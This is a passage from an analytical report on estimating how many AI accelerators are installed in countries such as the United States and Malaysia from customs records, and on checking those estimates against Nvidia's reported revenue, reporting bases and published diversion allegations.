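Even an accurate record may name a recipient that does not intend to keep the goods. Fortune (2026) reports that in the $2.5 billion Supermicro case, prosecutors accused the company's cofounder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, of sending servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, the records of the first delivery could have been correct in every field and still have led to a wrong estimate of where the servers were installed.

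Officials with access to confidential records face the same difficulty. When Singapore investigated servers that had gone to Malaysia, its minister K. Shanmugam said investigators did not know whether the servers had stayed there, according to Fortune (2025).

Financial records sometimes provide the missing location. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* describes Chinese documents that list a GB300 NVL72 rack in Shanghai as security for a $14 million loan. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, says it shipped racks to Malaysia under an export license. Both accounts could be true if someone moved a rack afterward, but confirming that the Shanghai rack was one of those shipped to Malaysia would require serial numbers.

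### From one company to a whole country

An audit of one company can correct for many of these errors. The Times had only a little over 200 shipments to Speedmatrix to examine, and it could also visit the company's addresses, look up its owners and ask its supplier for comment. One registered address was a dilapidated storefront with a construction company's sign. US officials who visited a Megaspeed data center in September 2024 found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, which an estimate based on imports alone would have counted as installed.

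A national count would require the same work for every importer, including those that nobody suspects, as well as complete export records. The United States has the largest stock, but its public records exclude the air and truck shipments that matter most.

Malaysia would be a more practical place to try, because its import records cover air freight and give values. An analyst could remove duplicate records, add up the values under the three codes, and divide the sum by Malaysia's official import total for the same codes and months. If the records covered 90 percent of the official value, their product descriptions could show what share of the imports were accelerators. With only 40 percent coverage, the analyst would need to know whether the missing importers bought the same kinds of goods, because leaving out a few large data center companies could easily change the estimated share.

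No one appears to have published such a count. The commercial databases are designed mainly for finding suppliers and customers, and their sellers have little reason to measure how much of a country's trade is missing. Journalists and investigators usually start with a suspicious company. Scaling up from Megaspeed to all of Malaysia would be misleading because reporters chose Megaspeed for its highly unusual purchases.

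## From trade flows to installed stock, and the check against vendor revenue

Without a published count from shipment records, a national estimate has to start from trade totals. These cover only what crosses the border, so the rest of the calculation needs other evidence. Analysts can compare the trade figures with a separate estimate of sales based on vendors' revenue.

### The stock equation

For one country over one year:

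stock at end = stock at start + imports + domestic output − re-exports − growth in uninstalled inventory − retirements

Every term is a number of accelerators. Re-exports here include accelerators that leave inside locally assembled machines, as in the calculation of retained imports.

| Term | Usual evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at start | An earlier estimate, often from vendors' sales | Its errors carry forward |
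| Imports | Customs data | Customs data give dollars, not accelerators |
| Domestic output | Chipmakers' disclosures | Nearly zero outside Taiwan and China |
| Re-exports | Customs data | Undeclared shipments are missing |
| Growth in uninstalled inventory | Company statements, site visits, satellite images | Rarely public |
| Retirements | An assumed lifespan | Almost no direct evidence |

Customs data therefore help with only two of the six terms.

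Domestic output means accelerators made in the country, not machines assembled there. If a plant in Texas builds 100 racks of 72 GPUs each from imported boards, the 7,200 GPUs count once, as imports, when the boards clear customs. Adding the finished racks as domestic output would give 14,400. Similarly, if a chip made in Arizona goes to Taiwan for packaging and comes back on a board, the import count already includes it.

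Boards that leave the country and return are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in US computer exports to foreign-made goods that American firms send on to countries such as Mexico for assembly. Many of these goods return at a much higher value. Foxconn has used this route for OpenAI's Stargate data centers. US exports of computers and related equipment rose from about $50 billion in 2023 to an annual rate of more than $150 billion in 2026, while imports approached $600 billion.

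If 1,000 GPUs enter the United States on boards worth $40 million, are exported to Mexico, and return in racks worth $50 million, the $90 million of imports looks like 1,800 GPUs at $50,000 each. Subtracting the $40 million export corrects the count only if the exporter reported the shipment.

Inventory affects an estimate of a year's installations only by how much it grows. If American warehouses hold 300,000 uninstalled accelerators in January and 500,000 in December, the year's additions to the installed stock are 200,000 lower than arrivals suggest. Vendors also hold unsold chips. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers. Any of these in Taiwan had not yet appeared in another country's imports, while any in an American warehouse had already been counted as US imports.

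Retirements have probably been small so far. Nvidia's compute revenue for the year to January 2023 was $11.3 billion, enough for about 900,000 A100s at roughly $12,000 each. By rated speed, those equal about 290,000 H100s. Even if all of them have since been scrapped, the loss is under 2 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the main vendors had sold by the end of 2025. Retirements will matter more once the much larger purchases of 2024 and 2025 wear out.

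### A US estimate for 2025

US imports under 8471.50, the code that includes servers, were worth about $165 billion in 2025. Two assumptions turn that into a number of accelerators:

accelerators = server imports × AI share of value / value per accelerator

Suppose AI servers made up 60 to 90 percent of the value and were worth $40,000 to $55,000 per accelerator, including each accelerator's share of the rest of the machine. The table also shows the midpoint of each range.

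| AI share of value | $55,000 each | $47,500 each | $40,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.8 million | 2.1 million | 2.5 million |
| 75% | 2.3 million | 2.6 million | 3.1 million |
| 90% | 2.7 million | 3.1 million | 3.7 million |

The estimate runs from 1.8 million to 3.7 million. Changing the AI share with the price fixed at its midpoint moves the estimate by about 1.0 million, while changing the price with the share fixed moves it by about 0.8 million. Better evidence on only one of the two inputs would still leave a wide range.

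The AI share is probably toward the middle of the 60 to 90 percent range. A 60 percent share would leave $66 billion of ordinary servers, far more than the $37 billion imported under the whole code in 2023. A 90 percent share would leave $16.5 billion, which would mean a steep fall in ordinary servers. Allowing $37 billion, the 2023 total, for ordinary goods gives an AI share of 78 percent. The price range covers most reported prices for Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, but HSBC's estimate for the GB200 is lower, at about $36,000 per GPU.

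This estimate covers GPUs that arrived in finished servers, before subtracting exports. It omits boards imported for assembly in the United States. If servers made up 72 percent of the value of GPU imports, as CSIS estimates, and AI servers made up 75 percent of server imports, other products carrying GPUs were worth about $48 billion. At $40,000 per GPU, they would add 1.2 million GPUs. But many of those boards may have gone to Mexico and returned in racks that the server total already includes, so adding all 1.2 million could count many of them twice.

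### What cheaper chips do to the count

The calculation also assumes that every accelerator costs about as much as one of Nvidia's, but custom chips can cost a small fraction of that. Epoch AI cites an estimate that Amazon pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2, and puts deliveries of that chip in 2025 at about 1.1 million.

Suppose all 1.1 million chips entered the United States in servers worth $10,000 per chip. They would account for $11 billion, or only 9 percent of the value of AI servers in the middle case. At $47,500 per chip, the formula would count that $11 billion as only about 230,000 chips. Counting all 1.1 million would raise the total from 2.6 million to 3.5 million, an increase of a third.

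The correction hardly changes the total computing power. It takes about 1.5 Trainium2s to match the rated speed of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100. If all the other accelerators match the B200, the correction adds less than 4 percent to the total in H100-equivalents. Cheap chips therefore affect a count of accelerators much more than an estimate of computing power.

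Google's TPUs could raise the count further. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on them in 2025, and that the year's two main models cost about $4,100 and $6,000 per chip. That is enough for two to three million chips worldwide, though it is unclear how many went to American data centers. In computing power, Google's chips supplied 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, compared with Nvidia's 2.96 million, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, which uses Epoch AI's data.

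Estimates for custom chips can also change abruptly. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of all Trainium2s delivered so far from 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a total. The earlier estimate relied on evidence from data center sites.

### Counting from revenue instead

Epoch AI's documented method for estimating Nvidia GPU sales starts from revenue, not customs data. Nvidia reports compute revenue separately from networking revenue. Compute revenue covers GPUs, servers, and a little software and cloud service. Epoch AI uses the company's comments to investors to split each quarter's compute revenue among GPU models, then divides each model's share by an estimated price per GPU. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, its 2025 generation, in the quarter ending in January 2025. At about $37,000 per GPU, that is roughly 300,000 GPUs.

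Epoch AI uses prices of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU for GB200 systems and $38,000 to $49,000 for GB300 systems. These are lower than the prices in the customs estimate because they represent what Nvidia receives, not the value of a complete server.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has given shipment totals that allow a direct check. Both sets of figures below run through October 2025 and exclude China.

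| GPU generation | Epoch AI's estimate | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% higher |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% lower |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | 2% lower |

Huang gave a figure of 6 million for Blackwell, but he counted the two silicon dies in each GPU separately, so reading it as the number of GPUs would double the true count.

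The two totals agree more closely than the method can guarantee, since most of the 90 percent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI's Hopper count is also not fully independent of Nvidia's figure. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a programming error that had made its prices too high. Fixing it would have pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure by more than seemed right, so the researchers raised their price assumptions slightly, and the count barely changed.

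Huang also said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from the 4 million Hoppers, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI allocates about $126 billion to Hopper. Rounding could explain some of the difference, as could server parts or cheaper GPUs that the model assigns to Hopper. The Blackwell shortfall could mean that Epoch AI's prices are too high or that it has assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper.

Revenue has a large advantage over customs data because Nvidia reports compute sales separately, while customs codes mix AI servers with ordinary ones. But a chip count based on revenue is worldwide and does not show which country the chips are in. Epoch AI counts chips as delivered when they are ready for installation and does not subtract retired chips.

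### Why US imports can exceed Nvidia's worldwide revenue

Nvidia's compute revenue for fiscal 2026, the year to January 25, 2026, was about $162 billion. This is its data center revenue minus networking. Data center revenue was $193.7 billion, the sum of $131.4 billion for the first three quarters (Epoch AI) and $62.3 billion for the fourth (NVIDIA, 2026). Networking revenue was about $13 billion the year before and grew 142 percent, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reports $215.9 Billion in FY 2026 Revenue*, which makes it about $31 billion for fiscal 2026.

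US imports under the three main codes were at least $197 billion in 2025, more than the largest vendor earned from compute worldwide. This total adds the $165 billion imported under 8471.50 to $31.8 billion under the other two codes, which covers only imports from Taiwan from January to July.

This is partly because the same GPU has several prices. In an illustration by Epoch AI, Nvidia pays contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000, and an American data center owner then pays $50,000 for it as part of a server. A million such GPUs add $40 billion to Nvidia's revenue and $50 billion to US imports.

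Imports also include goods that Nvidia did not sell. The table below adjusts Nvidia's revenue to reach a plausible import total. Most of the adjustments are assumptions, chosen to show the likely size of each.

| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's worldwide compute revenue | $162 billion | Fiscal 2026 |
| Systems that went to other countries | −$57 billion | Assumes 65% went to the United States |
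| Other server parts and assemblers' margins | +$19 billion | $10,000 for each $40,000 GPU, for the 72% of value that arrived in servers |
| Rival accelerators and their servers | +$20 billion | $11 billion for Trainium2, the rest assumed for TPUs and AMD |
| Ordinary servers | +$37 billion | All imports under 8471.50 in 2023 |
| Other goods under 8471.80 and 8473.30 | +$16 billion | Imports from Taiwan under these codes in 2023 |
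| Boards that left and returned | +$10 billion | Assumed |
| **Total** | **$207 billion** | |

The result is close to the recorded $197 billion, which excludes Taiwan's shipments under two of the codes from August to December and other suppliers' shipments under those codes for the whole year. The closeness is partly luck, since the result would fall by about $29 billion if only half of Nvidia's systems went to the United States. Still, ordinary causes are enough to explain why imports exceed revenue, without hidden sales or missing chips.

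We can also compare the two methods by number of GPUs. At $30,000 to $40,000 per GPU, $162 billion is 4.1 million to 5.4 million GPUs worldwide. If 50 to 70 percent went to the United States, that is 2.0 million to 3.8 million, almost the same range as the 1.8 million to 3.7 million from server imports. But both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap, and the trade estimate leaves out boards and includes rival chips.

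### Matching fiscal quarters to customs months

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its quarters run roughly from February to April, May to July, August to October and November to January. Customs data follow calendar months. The simplest way to align the two is to add up the customs months that match each fiscal quarter. Comparing Nvidia's November-to-January quarter with imports from October to December would introduce an avoidable error.

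When other data come only in calendar quarters, Epoch AI spreads sales evenly across each fiscal quarter. Nvidia's data center revenue was about $51 billion in the quarter to October 2025 and $62.3 billion in the quarter to January 2026. A third of the first figure plus two thirds of the second gives about $58.6 billion for October to December, 6 percent less than the second figure. This estimate is still a little off, because sales were probably growing within each quarter.

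Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, has a different calendar again. Its fiscal fourth quarter of 2025 ended on November 2.

Comparisons between imports and vendor revenue should account for the length of the quarter. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, up 12 percent from $115.8 billion in the previous quarter, but the quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Revenue per week would rise only about 4 percent, so an analyst who missed the extra week might wonder why imports had not kept up with revenue.

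Goods also reach the border after Nvidia has recorded the sale, because the server maker still has to build and ship the machine. If the lag is two months and sales are growing 20 percent a quarter, imports correspond to sales about 11 percent below the current level. When Nvidia's sales level off, imports may keep rising for another two months, after which the lag no longer creates a gap between the two.

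### Billing country, headquarters and destination

Nvidia reports revenue by country, but not by the country where the chips end up. Until fiscal 2026, it assigned revenue by billing location. It then switched to the location of its direct customers' headquarters and restated earlier years. The two versions of fiscal 2025, from Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* and edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, a copy of Nvidia's annual filing, show how much the switch changed the figures.

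| Country | Old basis | Headquarters basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | Included in other |
| Other | About $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Total | $130.5 billion | $130.5 billion |

Nvidia's change of reporting basis reassigns almost all of Singapore's $23.7 billion to other countries, although no chips moved. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) describes the old basis as shipping destination, which can't be right because Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for chips it delivered elsewhere.

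Revenue by customer headquarters is no better a guide to where chips are. Nvidia warns in its filing that both the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the headquarters location. In fiscal 2026, American customers accounted for $149.6 billion, or 69 percent of revenue, and Taiwanese customers for $42.3 billion. Many of the Taiwanese customers are server makers whose machines may go to Texas or Virginia. A GPU sold to a California server maker counts as American revenue even if the server goes to Malaysia.

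Knowing who ultimately owns the accelerators would not show where they are installed either. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud and internet customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI assumes that this share includes purchases through server makers. These companies run data centers in many countries, and an American company's purchase for a site in Ireland should appear in Irish imports, not American ones.

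Analysts should compare Nvidia's worldwide revenue with trade data for several countries and treat the US share as unknown. Nvidia's "United States" revenue is based on customers' nationality, so it isn't directly comparable with US imports, which reflect where the machines are located.

### Analysts who have used trade data to check Nvidia

Investment analysts have used Taiwan's exports to forecast Nvidia's results. In April 2025, Saleem reported in *UBS*, an article on the technology site Wccftech, that the bank UBS had looked at Taiwan's exports of computers other than laptops, which were $9.97 billion in February and $12.03 billion in March. UBS assumed that April would bring its usual 36 percent of the quarter's total and projected about $34 billion for the three months, up 58 percent from the quarter before. It forecast data center revenue of $42 billion for Nvidia, up 18 percent.

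Nvidia's later results imply that the actual figure was about $39 billion, an increase of roughly 10 percent. New US restrictions on the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, explain part of the shortfall. The gap between 58 percent and 10 percent shows how far the two series can diverge. UBS itself had warned that tariffs might be causing early purchases and that Taiwan's exports had not predicted Nvidia's sales in recent quarters.

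In May 2026, the research firm Culper used trade records to dispute Nvidia's account of where its sales went. Culper had shorted Nvidia's stock, so it stood to gain if investors believed its report. In the report's summary, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp*, Culper claims that more than 20 percent of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 compute revenue still came from Chinese demand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had repeatedly said that the company's share of the Chinese market was zero.

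Twenty percent of $162 billion is about $32 billion. Culper's largest piece of trade evidence is $4.6 billion of imports by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, from December 2024 to January 2026. About $4.0 billion of that came from Aivres, the California server maker. Adding the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro smuggling case brings the total to $7.1 billion, which is less than a quarter of the $32 billion, and some of the $7.1 billion falls outside fiscal 2026. The 20 percent estimate therefore depends heavily on other evidence, including a former Nvidia employee's guess of 20 to 40 percent.

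Culper's claim and Huang's could both be partly true, because Culper includes servers that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia, while Huang was describing Nvidia's market share in China. Maher, in *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA*, points out that Nvidia would record sales to Aivres as American because it classifies sales by the customer's headquarters. The trade records suggest that many of the machines went somewhere other than the United States, not that Nvidia invented the sales.

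Nvidia had already rejected the broader allegation. Huang said in November 2025 that the company had repeatedly tested and sampled data centers and "found no diversion". In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited Culper's claim and asked Nvidia's audit committee what records supported such statements.

In December 2025, a writer on X called Kakashii, apparently the same person who compiled the Malaysian trade figures, questioned whether Nvidia's claimed Blackwell shipments were consistent with its revenue and with American data center capacity, according to GMT8 Press (2025). This challenge did not use customs data. If Huang's 6 million had meant complete GPUs, they would have been worth about $220 billion at $37,000 each, far more than the $111.0 billion of compute revenue that Nvidia reported from February to October 2025. Three million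 GPUs would have been worth about half as much, which is much easier to reconcile with that revenue.

The investor Michael Burry then asked for photographs of GPUs in storage. Nvidia did not immediately respond to Benzinga, but the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo defended the company against concerns about its inventory and slow payments. Zitron's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron* reports that Nvidia had addressed some earlier doubts in a November memo that leaked to the press. Import records could not show whether GPUs were sitting in storage, because customs data do not distinguish a GPU in an American warehouse from one in a working data center.

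None of these analysts seems to have used customs data to audit Nvidia's total revenue.

### How large an error customs data could reveal

Such an audit would estimate Nvidia's revenue from trade data and check whether the reported figure differed from the estimate by more than the method's own errors could explain. For a full year of US imports, reasonable allowances for those errors might be as follows.

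| Source of uncertainty | Effect on estimated revenue |
|---|---|
| AI share of server imports (60 to 90 percent) | ±20% |
| US share of Nvidia's sales (50 to 70 percent) | ±17% |
| Boards that cross the border repeatedly | ±10% |
| Other server parts and assemblers' margins | ±8% |
| Rival accelerators | ±5% |

If these errors are independent, they combine to about 30 percent, or nearly $50 billion on compute revenue of $162 billion. Customs data might therefore show that a third of Nvidia's reported sales were false, but could not show that 5 or 10 percent were. If several of the errors ran in the same direction, even a discrepancy of a third could go unnoticed.

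An analyst who used exports from Taiwan and Mexico to the whole world would not have to guess the US share. The combined uncertainty would fall to about 24 percent, or $39 billion, if the analyst also removed the Taiwanese goods that Mexico re-exports. After that, better evidence on the AI share would reduce the uncertainty most. Import records that list server models could provide this evidence for some countries, though not for the United States.

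A single quarter is a much weaker test. A two-month lag alone could create a difference of 11 percent, and US and Taiwanese records of the same trade differed by 40 percent over five months in 2023 and 2024. Comparing year-to-year changes would cancel constant errors, but companies changed how they used the product codes in mid-2025, so the errors may not be constant.

Whether the check catches an error depends on the kind of error as well as its size. Invented sales involve no goods, so enough of them should make recorded trade fall short of revenue. If Nvidia recorded real sales a month early, the goods would still arrive, and the gap would look like an ordinary shipping delay. Recording the wrong country for a customer would not change the worldwide trade total. If buyers were storing GPUs they could not use, revenue and imports would still agree, but both would overstate the installed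 stock.
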